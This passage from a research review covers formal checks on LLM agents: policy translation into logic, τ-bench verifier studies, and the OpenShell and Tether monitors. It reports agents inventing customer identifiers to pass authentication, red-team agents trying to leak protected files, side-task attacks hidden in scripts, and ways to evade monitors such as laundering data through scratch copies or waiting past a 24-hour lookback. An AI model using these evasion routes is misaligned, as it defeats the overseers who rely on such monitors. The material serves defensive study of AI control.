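Agent-C, MENTOR and Soteria all enforce formal rules that a person or a language model has translated from a written policy. Their proofs take these rules as given, so they can't show that the rules match what the policy's author meant.

### One sentence, two rules

Suppose a company's policy contains the sentence "The agent must not refund a disputed charge until a manager has reviewed it." For one particular charge, let *dispute* mean that the customer disputes it, *review* that a manager reviews it, and *refund* that the agent refunds it while it is in dispute. A translator could reuse the pattern of the authentication rule:

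Rule A: (¬*refund* U *review*) ∨ □¬*refund*

Or the translator could apply the same pattern afresh from every dispute:

Rule B: □(*dispute* → ((¬*refund* U *review*) ∨ □¬*refund*))

Rule A requires a review at some time before the refund, while Rule B requires one between the dispute and the refund. Both seem to fit the sentence. Suppose a manager reviews the charge on Monday because it is unusually large, and finds nothing wrong. On Wednesday the customer disputes it because the goods never arrived, and on Thursday the agent refunds it. Rule A accepts this trace (*review*, *dispute*, *refund*), but Rule B rejects it because the review came before the dispute.

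If the company meant Rule B but its supervisor enforces Rule A, the agent can pay out on disputes that no manager has seen. The proof that the agent never breaks Rule A is still correct, but it concerns the wrong property. The opposite mistake is less dangerous, but it would delay refunds for a second review that the company didn't intend to require.

Software can find such a trace by building an automaton for the traces that satisfy Rule A and violate Rule B, then searching for the shortest one, which here is the three-event trace above. (Any trace that satisfies Rule B also satisfies Rule A.) But the software can't determine which rule the company wanted, because the sentence can be read either way.

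### Planetarium and the models of 2026

Language models used to mistranslate even clear descriptions. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured this with the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning software. A PDDL *domain* file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects. A *problem* file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end. The model received a domain file and an English description, and had to write the problem file.

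A planner can confirm that a problem file has a solution, but the file may still describe the wrong problem. Suppose the task is to stack three blocks, with *a* on *b* and *b* on *c*. If the model leaves out "*b* on *c*", the planner will find a plan that leaves *c* on the table by itself. But a file that adds "*c* is on the table" is correct, because *c* has to be there anyway. Planetarium therefore compares each file with a reference file as follows.

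1. It turns both files into graphs, with a node for every object and every fact, and labelled edges that connect each fact to its objects.
2. It completes each goal by adding the facts that must be true in every goal state the planner could reach, such as "*c* is on the table".
3. It looks for a one-to-one matching of the objects that makes the two graphs identical.

Zuo and colleagues prove that this procedure accepts a file if and only if it represents the same planning problem as the reference. For tasks such as "build a tower of three blocks", it also accepts any choice of blocks.

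Of the files that GPT-4o wrote in 2024, 96.1% were syntactically valid and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. Google's Gemma 2 27B, the best of the models with extra training on the task, got 34.2% correct. Many of the errors came from models adding object types that the supplied domain file didn't have, apparently because other published versions of the same domains do.

Dantas and colleagues cite the 24.8% to 34.2% range in their August 2026 review as evidence that specification is the bottleneck of the whole field. Newer models have made those figures obsolete. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave about 60 Planetarium problems to each of three models and allowed up to two repairs in response to error reports. The table shows the share of files that passed Planetarium's equivalence check.

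| Model | First attempt | After repair | After repair, with a worked example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.3% | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |

Their problems were smaller than most, averaging about 18 facts across Planetarium and a similar benchmark, while 97% of the problems in the full Planetarium collection have more than 20. But the older GPT-4.1-mini did badly on the same problems, so easier problems can't explain most of the improvement. Getting all 60 files correct is still compatible with an error rate of almost 5%.

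It is less clear how well these models handle planning problems that involve time and quantities. With a worked example, GPT-5.5's files matched the reference in 13% of cases and Opus 4.7's in 22%. However, this stricter comparison also counts harmless differences as errors. On Planetarium, it rejected 23% of the files that Opus wrote without an example, although all of them were equivalent to the reference. True accuracy on the harder problems could therefore be much higher.

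Both studies supply a correct domain file, as *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out for Planetarium. For an agent, this would be like already having correct tool contracts.

Results for temporal logic are similarly good, at least for sentences with one clear meaning. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several models translate a sentence, compares the automata of their formulas, and uses the differences to guide the models towards one formula. It reached 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered sets of sentences. But before testing, the researchers removed 48.43% of the data in the existing benchmarks because ambiguities and inconsistencies left no reliable answer to compare a translation with. The disputed-charge sentence has the same problem. A better model won't fix it, and neither would agreement among several models, since they may all settle on Rule A.

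### Asking, splitting and testing

The simplest remedy is to ask the company's manager whether Thursday's refund should have gone ahead. The manager can easily answer that, even if they can't read Rule A or Rule B.

Some evidence suggests that readable descriptions help people check rules. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool for analysing the policies that control who may use which cloud resources. The tool converts a policy into an automaton, and a language model turns this into a simpler description of the requests the policy allows. The tool then measures how closely the description matches the policy, and uses the formally derived version instead if the match is too poor. In a user study, the tool raised accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task.

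Another remedy is to translate a requirement in parts. In nl2spec, a 2023 tool, a language model proposes a translation for each part of a sentence, and the user can correct, delete or add parts before the model writes the whole formula. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, measured nl2spec's accuracy at 73.16% on instructions for robots. They allowed no user corrections, to make the comparison with other methods fair, so the figure leaves out the tool's main advantage.

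Correct parts can still combine into a wrong whole. Most of the errors that Sundarsingh and colleagues found in their own system came from misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o produced

◇(*monument* ∧ *photo*) ∧ □*monument*

when the right formula was

◇(*monument* ∧ *photo* ∧ □*monument*).

The first formula requires the robot to be at the monument throughout the run, including the start. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) addresses this by having the model write an intermediate form, which a fixed, structure-preserving procedure translates into temporal logic. The model can still misread the sentence when it writes the intermediate form.

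Testing a rule on example traces catches some misreadings of the written instructions. MENTOR, the system that guides an agent through a procedure, runs such tests when it translates a company's manual into rules. One language model writes the rules, and another writes traces of tool calls and results and labels each trace as compliant or not. A program applies the rules to the traces and reports every disagreement with the labels to the first model, which can revise the rule or contest the label by citing the manual. A third model settles any remaining disagreements.

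Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement at the end is evidence that the translation is correct, but not proof. The quality of the translation also depends heavily on which model writes the rules. An agent based on the small model Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64% of one set of office tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, but on 34% with rules from two other models.

The tests can also share the rules' mistakes, because language models write both from the same manual. If both models take "reviewed" to mean "reviewed at any time", the trace *review*, *dispute*, *refund* gets the label "compliant" and Rule A passes. Labels from people who know the policy's purpose are better evidence. *SCOPE* (2026) compiles written policies into programs and revises them against labelled examples. When it repairs a failure, it looks at similar cases that the program already gets right, to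 avoid breaking them. Even with better labels, an example can distinguish the two readings only if it would get a different label under each, and somebody has to think of such examples or have software search for them.

### A statistical bound on translation errors

ConformalNL2LTL has a language model build a formula one symbol at a time and can guarantee a chosen success rate under certain assumptions. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of answers just large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability.

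The user first needs a calibration set of, say, 200 instructions with correct formulas. At every step of each formula, the system samples the next symbol ten times from each of two models and records how often each model produces the correct one. An instruction's score is the lowest of these frequencies across all its steps and both models. For a target of 95%, the system sets a threshold so that at least 191 of the 200 scores reach it.

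For a new instruction, the system keeps every symbol that the first model proposes at least as often as the threshold requires. If only one remains, the system uses it. If several remain, it runs the second model and keeps only the symbols that pass for both models. If there is still more than one, the user chooses.

With a target of 99%, the system translated 99.24% of test instructions correctly and consulted the user on 4% of the formulas. Without the second model, it consulted the user on 36.5% of them. A version that always took the first model's most frequent symbol and never consulted the user was right 87.4% of the time.

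The guarantee assumes that new instructions come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and that the user always picks the correct symbol when it is offered. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested what happens when the first assumption fails by calibrating the system on delivery tasks and then giving it other kinds, such as sending messages and answering people's questions. Accuracy fell to 84.5%, against a target of 99%. The system asked for help with only 6% of these formulas, so it mostly failed to detect that it was less reliable on these tasks.

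"Correct" also means correct according to whoever wrote the calibration formulas. In one instruction, a robot must avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. It isn't clear whether the robot may make the delivery before it reaches the street. The researchers decided that it may, and counted the other reading as an error. In the case of the disputed charge, a calibration set written by someone who prefers Rule A would push the system towards Rule A, and the guarantee would still be valid.

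The bound applies to one instruction at a time. If a company translates 30 rules and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong. The company would still need to review the rules manually, but that risk is low enough to keep the review manageable.

### From an agent's instructions to policy code

Several systems now apply these methods to the documents that companies already write for their agents. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) starts from the agent's system prompt, its tool definitions and the company's policy documents. It produces rules in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for specifying who may do what. Ordinary code derives the vocabulary of the rules from the tool definitions, so that part doesn't depend on a model's interpretation. A language model then writes the rules,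 and another judges whether they reflect the original instructions. These two steps repeat until the rules reach a set quality. Amazon also sells a service of this general kind, Automated Reasoning checks, which *VERAFI* (2025) describes as a practical use of research on translating policies into rules that a solver can check.

How far to trust the judge in such a loop is an open question. Rosa and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether a planning file was faithful to its description, and checked 24 of its verdicts by hand. The judge was right in 13 cases, but accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. Stronger models may well do better, but the result is a good reason to measure a judge's accuracy before relying on it.

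VIGIL, the checker for agent skills, uses a model to translate a skill's policy into formal rules. The model may use only actions and terms that appear in its inputs, which include the policy, the allowed rule forms and a vocabulary recovered from the trace. If it can't express a rule with these, Li and colleagues instruct it to output "Unsupported" instead of guessing, so a company can tell which sentences of its policy aren't enforced.

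### Harm that nobody wrote down

Even a perfect translation of a policy into formal rules covers only what was written in the policy. An agent with access to email and a command line can do harm in more ways than any policy lists, and many of these depend on circumstances the policy's author did not foresee.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares instructions for machines to contracts between people. Economists regard practically all contracts as incomplete, because the parties can't foresee and describe every situation. An employee told to carry boxes across a room will still walk around a vase in the way, because ordinary norms fill the gaps in the instructions. A robot that has only the instructions may knock the vase over. Stuart Russell similarly argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that people can't write a complete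 and correct objective for a machine, and that a capable machine pursuing an incomplete one may badly damage whatever it leaves out.

Some harms are also hard to express even when people have thought of them. NeuroSTAR found that the main difficulty in formalising driving laws was the vocabulary, the basic facts from which the formulas are built. The earlier rule "be fair to the customer" has the same problem.

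A narrow rule can still be worth proving even if it is incomplete. A supervisor that enforces "no refund before authentication" prevents an expensive kind of mistake, even though the rule doesn't define good behaviour. Russell's warning applies most directly to objectives, which a machine pursues. A missing prohibition is a less serious gap, because the supervisor fails to prevent only that one harm while the other prohibitions still hold. Adding a prohibition can never make a forbidden trace acceptable, but it can cause harm if it blocks an action that someone urgently needs.

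Those who build such systems often limit their claims accordingly. *LEANGUARD* claims its guarantees only relative to a reviewed policy and trusted inputs. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which translates programs and their requirements into a language with an automatic verifier, avoids calling the result end-to-end verification because nobody has proved the translations correct. It recommends that users check the translations for mistakes.

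This reply is convincing for rules about tool calls and recorded facts, and the objection doesn't show that such proofs are false or useless. But the reply doesn't answer the objection to the broader claim that an agent is harmless if it satisfies all its formal rules. Thirty proved rules exclude only the thirty kinds of trace they describe, so if the agent loses the customer's money in some other way, the supervisor will allow it until someone notices the loss and writes another rule.

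## What agents do after an action is blocked: the τ-bench study

When a supervisor refuses a tool call, the customer's request is still unfinished, and a proof about the supervisor doesn't cover what the agent does next. Much of the evidence about that comes from τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench. τ-bench is the customer-service benchmark used to test Agent-C.

### Tasks with one right ending

For *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a simulated shop and a simulated airline, each with a database, a written policy and a set of tools. Seven of the shop's 15 tools and six of the airline's 13 change the database. A language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see.

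In one retail task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so her script has her choose whichever option saves her more money. The agent has to work out both amounts, tell her them, and return the bottle.

Each script allows only one correct outcome, so a program can score a run by comparing the final database with the expected one and looking for the required amounts in the agent's messages. The program does not check how the agent reached that outcome. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent that made the return without asking Mei to confirm it would break the policy and could still get full marks.

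### Three agent designs

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, therefore examined the traces as well as the final databases. They compared three designs.

- In *Tool-Calling*, the software runs the model's calls immediately.
- In *Triad*, the same model plans the next step, writes the call and then acts as a *verifier* that approves or rejects it. After a rejection, the model sees the reason and can try again.
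- *Triad-Safety* works the same way, but the verifier's prompt also contains the policy's safety rules.

This verifier is a weaker safeguard than the supervisors in earlier sections. It is a language model that can misjudge a call, and after three rejections in one turn the software runs the last proposal anyway. (That happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs.)

The study used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with about 20 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each design attempted every task three times with each model. A script searched the traces for three kinds of violation: changing data before authenticating the customer, acting without the customer's confirmation, and using made-up data. The *success rate* is the share of tasks with the right outcome. It is the sum of the safe success rate and the *unsafe success rate*, which covers successful runs with at least one violation.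 The table shows the success rate, with the safe success rate in brackets.

| Model and tasks | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

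Safe success was below 5% in 11 of the 12 cases. But it was also very low without a verifier, and adding one never reduced it, so blocking can't be the main cause. The verifier's clearest drawback was that agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with it, which is part of what the researchers call the verifier tax.

### Invented identifiers

The verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of the non-compliant calls that the agents proposed, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. Even so, most successes were unsafe, largely because the agents often invented identifiers, such as customer details that nobody had given them.

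A check on the sequence of actions doesn't catch this. Suppose the agent must identify the customer before it changes an order. It calls the identification tool with made-up details that happen to match an account. The tool returns "success", an automaton like the one for refunds moves to CLEARED, and the agent changes the order. Every call came in the right sequence. Agent-C's rule about order details would also accept the change if the order belonged to the matching account, because the rule compares the calls with each other and with the shop's records, but not with what the customer wrote.

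The verifier's instructions contributed to the problem. They required it to approve every customer search, since the agent can't identify anyone without searching. That makes sense for a rule about the order of actions, but it also lets through searches with invented details.

Sah and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rejecting any identifier that doesn't appear in earlier tool results. Ordinary code could do this, much as Soteria requires refund amounts to come from a reservation lookup. For the first search, the check would also have to accept details from the customer's messages. It would then show only that the customer had supplied those details, which could be stolen.

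### How 94% interception can leave 4% safe success

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and proposes 300 forbidden calls. The verifier blocks 282 of them (94%), and the other 18 run, each in a different task. These calls, such as the search with invented details, get the agent into an account, so 16 of the 18 tasks end with the database in the correct state. No violation occurs in the remaining 82 tasks, but the agent completes only four of them.

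The success rate is then 20%, with 16 percentage points from unsafe successes and 4 from safe ones. The interception rate can be high while the safe success rate is low, because the first is a share of calls and the second is a share of tasks.

A verifier that also blocked the last 18 calls would eliminate the violations, but safe success would stay at 4% unless the agent found a permitted way to finish some of those tasks. If it did so in four of the 16 tasks that had succeeded unsafely, safe success would rise to 8%.

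### Recovery after a rejection

In one airline run, a customer demanded a full refund for a ticket he said he had booked ten hours earlier. The reservation showed an older date, but the agent prepared to pay the refund anyway. The verifier rejected the refund and cited the cancellation rule. The agent then explained the rule, kept to it when the customer insisted, and transferred him to a human, which was the correct outcome.

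Such recoveries were uncommon. Sah and colleagues measure *recovery* as the share of runs that succeeded despite at least one blocked call. They report rates from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to near zero on retail tasks. The near-zero figure for this model is based on only three rejections for safety reasons. After rejections for other reasons, it completed about 17% of its retail tasks. These rates also count unsafe successes, so safe recovery was probably rarer.

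A low recovery rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent succeeds when nothing is blocked. Across both Triad designs, the success rate was 21.3% for runs with neither rejections nor tool errors, 18.7% for runs with only rejections, and 7.7% for runs with both. The models failed most tasks even without rejections or tool errors, and rejections alone made a fairly small difference.

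In their review, Dantas and colleagues interpret the study differently, describing agents that respond to a block by trying one invented identifier after another until the task is stuck. The study's logs give little support for this as the usual pattern. More than 95% of the verifier's rejections were not immediately followed by another. Agents without a verifier, which were never blocked by one, also had almost no safe successes.

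### Results with other guards and stronger models

The study covers one benchmark, two small models and one kind of enforcement, so its figures may not carry over to other agents. Agent-C achieved much better results on the same tasks. Its safe success rate on retail tasks reached 42% even with Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than either model here, so model size alone can't explain the difference. Part of the difference may come from how violations were defined. Kamath and colleagues counted only breaches of their own formal rules, which would not detect invented customer details that match a real account. Some of their safe successes might count as unsafe under this study's stricter definition.

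A newer study, *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), used GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. It divided the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench into 24 where the agent must refuse a forbidden change and 26 where it must make a permitted one. The table shows average success over four attempts.

| Safeguard | Agent must refuse | Agent must act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Code that checks calls | 96.9% | 21.2% |
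| Language model that checks calls and advises after a block | 100% | 44.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 97.9% | 58.7% |

The code check made the agent better at refusing but halved its success at permitted changes. The overall average fell only from 64.0% to 57.5%, so reporting it alone would have hidden much of this.

PolicyGuide follows each request through a flowchart of the policy and gives the agent the next required step before it replies to the customer, so the agent gets help before it makes a forbidden call. This doesn't guarantee compliance, because PolicyGuide intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, and an agent that immediately repeats the call can get it through. Consistency also remained poor. All four attempts succeeded on only 34.6% of the tasks that required a change.

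*LEANGUARD* checks each call against formal rules and was tested with five Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters. Task success on τ²-bench was 72.7% without the guard and 68.9% when the agent was told only that its call had not run. When the agent was also told which rule it had broken and given a hint, success was 70.9%, and the difference from the unguarded agent could easily be due to chance.

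Agents later met the missing requirement and carried out the refused action in 34 of 620 cases after a bare refusal, compared with 48 of 526 after a hint. Task success can be high despite these low rates because many of the refused actions should never happen. For 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, the researchers also had software search for a similar call that the rules allow. It found one, with a proof, in 88 cases, usually one that sent the refund to the original payment method. They ran this search after the experiment, so it is unclear whether agents would have used the suggestions well.

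Enforcement therefore does not inevitably result in near-zero safe success. The newer tests suggest, though, that blocking an action without telling the agent what to do next can reduce task completion, and that adding this guidance often helps.

### Refusing bad actions and admitting good ones

A guard can fail by allowing a forbidden action or by refusing a permitted one. Putting the policy in a leading model's prompt doesn't prevent either error. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent set up this way allowed forbidden calls in 13–15% of runs designed to provoke violations and rejected around 9% of harmless requests.

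Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured this trade-off for commands that an agent types into a command line. The test contained 7,944 invalid commands and 1,986 valid ones. The checker can test whether a command's syntax is correct, whether the program exists, and whether its help text lists the options used.

| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands refused |
|---|---|---|
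| Syntax and program | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, program and all options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but skipping one ambiguous type of option | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The first two checks test exactly what makes a command invalid, so they refused no valid commands. The option check caught most of the other errors, but it sometimes refused a working option because help texts are incomplete. Skipping the ambiguous type let no invalid commands through, but only because the test contained none of that type.

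The harm from wrong refusals depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. If 50 of its 1,000 commands were invalid, a guard using the third set of checks would refuse about 48 of them and 67 valid ones, so most of its refusals would be wrong. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking a command only when an exact check fails, and warning when an option looks doubtful.

The same trade-off appears when an agent edits code. If it specifies an edit by line number and the file has since shifted by one line, the edit usually changes the wrong lines without any error. Such edits corrupted 99.1% of the files in the test. A cautious program that applies an edit only if it can clearly identify the surrounding text made one such mistake in 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51% of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a more permissive program.

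These checks test only whether an action is valid, so a well-formed command that deletes the wrong database would pass. Althoubi also assumes the agent isn't trying to evade the guard, and doesn't measure whether agents recover from wrong refusals. A coding agent may lose only one step to such a refusal, but the recovery rates above are a reason to test this.

### How certain the field's main findings are

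Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a system developed in medicine, to grade the evidence for nine principal claims. Each claim started at "High" and lost one level for any of these problems its evidence had: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions far from real use, and too little data. The lowest level, "Very Low", means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

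| Claim | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | one benchmark, 16 agents | Moderate |
| Over 90% of translations into temporal logic are syntactically correct | at least four studies | Moderate |
| 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into planning problems have the right meaning | one benchmark | Very Low |
| Run-time enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains | two studies | Very Low |
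| Checks of workflow graphs find structural defects in under a second | one study, 18 workflows | Very Low |
| Probabilistic monitoring warns up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | one study | Very Low |
| Enforcement reduces safe success | one study | Very Low |
| Self-criticism improves plans by about 20% | one study | Very Low |
| A language with a built-in verifier leads to 86% proof success | one study | Very Low |

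Each of the seven claims at the lowest level lost points for weaknesses in the studies, narrow test conditions and too little data. The two "Moderate" claims each lost one level, the first for too little data and the second for conflicting results. GRADE's own guidelines start observational studies at "Low", and Dantas and colleagues advise readers who prefer that standard to lower every rating by one level.

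The low rating for translation into planning problems has proved justified, since models from 2026 do far better on the same benchmark. The study cited for the claim that enforcement reduces safe success found no such reduction. The rating for 100% conformance reflects how little testing there has been, but Agent-C's guarantee rests on a proof.

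## Monitors for long-running agents and changing tools: OpenShell and Tether

A customer-service run is usually short, and its tools stay the same throughout. NVIDIA (2026) describes agents that work for hours on one task, open files, use the internet and start other agents. Nobody can list in advance everything such an agent will need, so over a run of several days it will ask for new permissions. The work stops if the company refuses them all, but if a person judges each request separately, the agent may end up with a combination that nobody would have approved. Granting a single request for a twentieth permission, for example, creates 19 new pairs of permissions, for a total of 190.

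### Checking a new permission with a solver

OpenShell is NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. According to NVIDIA, it denies access by default and accepts changes to its policy while an agent is running. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks outgoing requests and, NVIDIA says, can allow a read but block a write through the same service.

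*What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, September 2026) introduced a *policy prover* for OpenShell. The prover turns permissions into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, the solver that Agent-C also uses. An example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) can illustrate the method. A company keeps its inventory in data/servers.csv. The agent may read this file for local checks, but its contents must not leave the company. The agent then asks to post status reports to GitHub.

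```
Old policy   Read(f):  f is in data/ or scratch/
             Send(h):  never

New policy   Read(f):  f is in data/ or scratch/
             Send(h):  h is api.github.com
```

The simplest check is a *containment query*, which tests whether any request *q* satisfies New(*q*) ∧ ¬Old(*q*). If none does, the new policy grants nothing extra and needs no review. Here the solver finds one, a request to api.github.com, but this is just the permission the agent asked for.

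Watson treats more specialised questions as further formulas for the same solver. One can describe the forbidden flow of data:

Read(*f*) ∧ Send(*h*) ∧ Sensitive(*f*) ∧ External(*h*)

Under the old policy this is unsatisfiable, because Send(*h*) is false for every host. It would also be unsatisfiable under a policy that allowed sending but blocked reads of the data folder. When the policy grants both permissions, the solver returns *f* = data/servers.csv and *h* = api.github.com. This counterexample shows that the policy lets the agent read that file and send data to that host, but not that the agent has leaked the file or intends to. The reviewer can then refuse the request or withdraw access to the data folder.

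An unsatisfiable answer covers every file and host that the formulas can describe, which no set of tests could do. This matters more now that agents also write policies. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which introduces a Z3-based checker for a different policy language, warns that an agent may fit its policy to the existing tests and then fail badly in production. Policies written by people can also permit more than they appear to. *Policy Prover*, the documentation for a separate tool that checks sandbox policies, gives the example of a list of permitted connections that a wildcard in the port range makes much too broad.

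In November, Raman (2026) explained in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that OpenShell is adopting Cedar partly because comparing two Cedar policies is *decidable*. This means that some procedure always reaches a correct yes or no answer, which isn't true of first-order logic in general.

A more basic limit is that the prover examines only what the policy permits, not what the agent has already done. Suppose the agent copied the inventory into scratch/report.txt on Tuesday. On Wednesday the reviewer withdraws access to the data folder and permits requests to GitHub. The flow formula is now unsatisfiable because the agent can no longer read any file on the sensitive list, but the agent can still upload the copy.

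### Labels that follow the data

Tether, which researchers at Google and two universities published in November 2026, handles this case by attaching a label to every file and updating it as data moves. Its *security state* has three parts:

- the *context taint*, a label for what the model has seen so far
- the agent's privilege level, either ordinary user or administrator
- a map from each file or network address to its label

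In the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, a label consists of a confidentiality level (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) and a mark for whether the data is trusted. Data combined from several sources gets the strictest of their labels.

A rule in the policy language names a type of action and a condition on the state. In simplified notation, the rule for the inventory could be:

```
rule keep_inventory_inside
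on upload(file, host)
allow if label(file) is Public, otherwise deny
```

| Step | Command | Label of the report afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | Public | allow |
| 2 | Copy the inventory over the report | Sensitive | allow |
| 3 | Upload the report again | Sensitive | deny |

The first and third commands are identical, so a check on the command alone can't distinguish them. Extra copies through temporary files make no difference, because each copy inherits the label.

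A monitor that stores past events instead of labels has trouble detecting such chains. Sistla and colleagues show this with Dogwood, a system from Amazon Web Services that adds conditions on past events to Cedar. A rule that detects one copy misses a chain of two, so each sequence of copying operations needs its own pattern. With three kinds of operation, covering every chain of up to four copies takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns. Dogwood also looks back at most 24 hours by default, so an agent that runs for days could avoid detection by uploading the copy more than a day later. Raman presents Cedar as a path to temporal policies for OpenShell, which would have the same weakness if they work like Dogwood's.

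Labels also have a drawback in long runs. If the agent displays the inventory instead of copying it, the contents enter the model's context and the taint rises to Sensitive. The tested policy then stops the agent from sending anything except to local and approved services. None of Tether's actions lowers the taint, so one careless read on the first day restricts the agent for the rest of the run. Sistla and colleagues say an action for lowering labels would be easy to add, but someone would still have to decide when it is safe to use.

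### Inferring what a program does

An agent at a command line can run a script whose name and arguments reveal almost nothing about its effects. Tether therefore runs each command provisionally and observes what it does.

1. The command runs on a temporary layer over the file system, so its changes don't yet reach the real files.
2. A tracer records its *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or a connection, for example.
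3. Tether keeps a list of the files each process has read. If the process then writes a file, Tether records a copy from one source or a combination of several. If the process sends something over the network, Tether records an upload of every file on the list.
4. A proxy holds each outgoing request until the policy has approved everything the command has done so far.
5. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the file changes. Otherwise it discards them, though it can't recall a request that the proxy has already forwarded.

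The third step is deliberately cautious. If a script reads one file and writes unrelated text to another, Tether still treats this as a copy. This causes some false alarms, but otherwise Tether would have to guess which bytes came from where.

### The proved part and the tested part

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean. They run the same definition as the monitor and prove properties of it. Some of the proofs concern the language itself and show that adding a permissive rule can't override an existing rule's denial, nothing can bypass a policy marked as required, rule order doesn't matter, and a denied action leaves the security state unchanged.

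Other proofs cover the 24-rule policy used in the tests. They show that seven properties hold for every starting state and for traces of any length. For example, an agent that starts without Secret data in its context never gets any. The main step is to show by induction that the taint stays below Secret. Only reading a file or receiving network data can raise the taint, and the rules allow these actions only if the source's label is at most Sensitive. Combining two labels that are at most Sensitive gives another such label, so an allowed action can't raise the taint to Secret. The full theorem also covers Secret data that the agent has copied elsewhere, which requires the labels to follow the data. A language model wrote the proofs, but Lean checks each step, so their correctness doesn't depend on the model.

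All these proofs are about sequences of abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". Nobody has proved that Tether infers the right actions from the system calls. If it misses a copy, the new file keeps a label that is too low, and the theorem no longer applies to the real computer. The guarantee covers the actions Tether allows, and it assumes that the inference is correct and, as with every supervisor, that mediation is complete.

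Sistla and colleagues tested the inference in two ways. In the first, a program generated random networks of file operations, carried them out with randomly chosen commands and system calls, and compared the monitor's decisions and final labels with the correct ones. In the second, a Gemini 3.8 Flash agent tried to leak a protected file or change a forbidden one. These tests exposed several gaps, including one involving hard links, which give a file a second name. The attacker's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether. However, the attack test had ten tasks with at most 15 rounds each, or at most 150 rounds in total. Even if the attacker had failed in 150 independent rounds, that would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 2%.

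### How well Tether separates attacks from ordinary work

The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, in which agents did an ordinary job and, in some runs, also pursued a harmful side task. The baseline was Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that uses a language model, here Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows the share of attacks each monitor caught and, in brackets, the share of harmless runs it wrongly blocked.

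| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% (2.3%) | 100% (5.0%) |
| Auto Mode | 86.9% (35.3%) | 97.9% (5.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy in its instructions | 82.4% (14.7%) | 98.6% (1.7%) |

Tracing system calls helps most with attacks hidden inside scripts, which Auto Mode missed. But the 100% figure applies only to runs in which Tether can model every action. Sistla and colleagues count 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena as requiring a judgement about content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious. Many others involve databases or background processes. A stricter policy could block these, but the researchers don't report how much harmless work it would stop.

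They also refined the policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too much, so the false-alarm rates may be higher on new tasks. Even the combined rate of 4.7% is high for long-running agents. If an agent does 20 such tasks one after another and the errors are independent, Tether has a 62% chance of wrongly blocking at least one. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, which a company might well want to hear about. Another 17 came from reads of sensitive files, for example when a search of the whole disk opened them along the way.

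### Old traces and new monitors: AgentDojo and STAC

A general-purpose rule would be easier to carry from one agent to another than a policy written for particular files. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five such rules. Each requires an earlier approval before a certain kind of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
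- moving money
- sending data out
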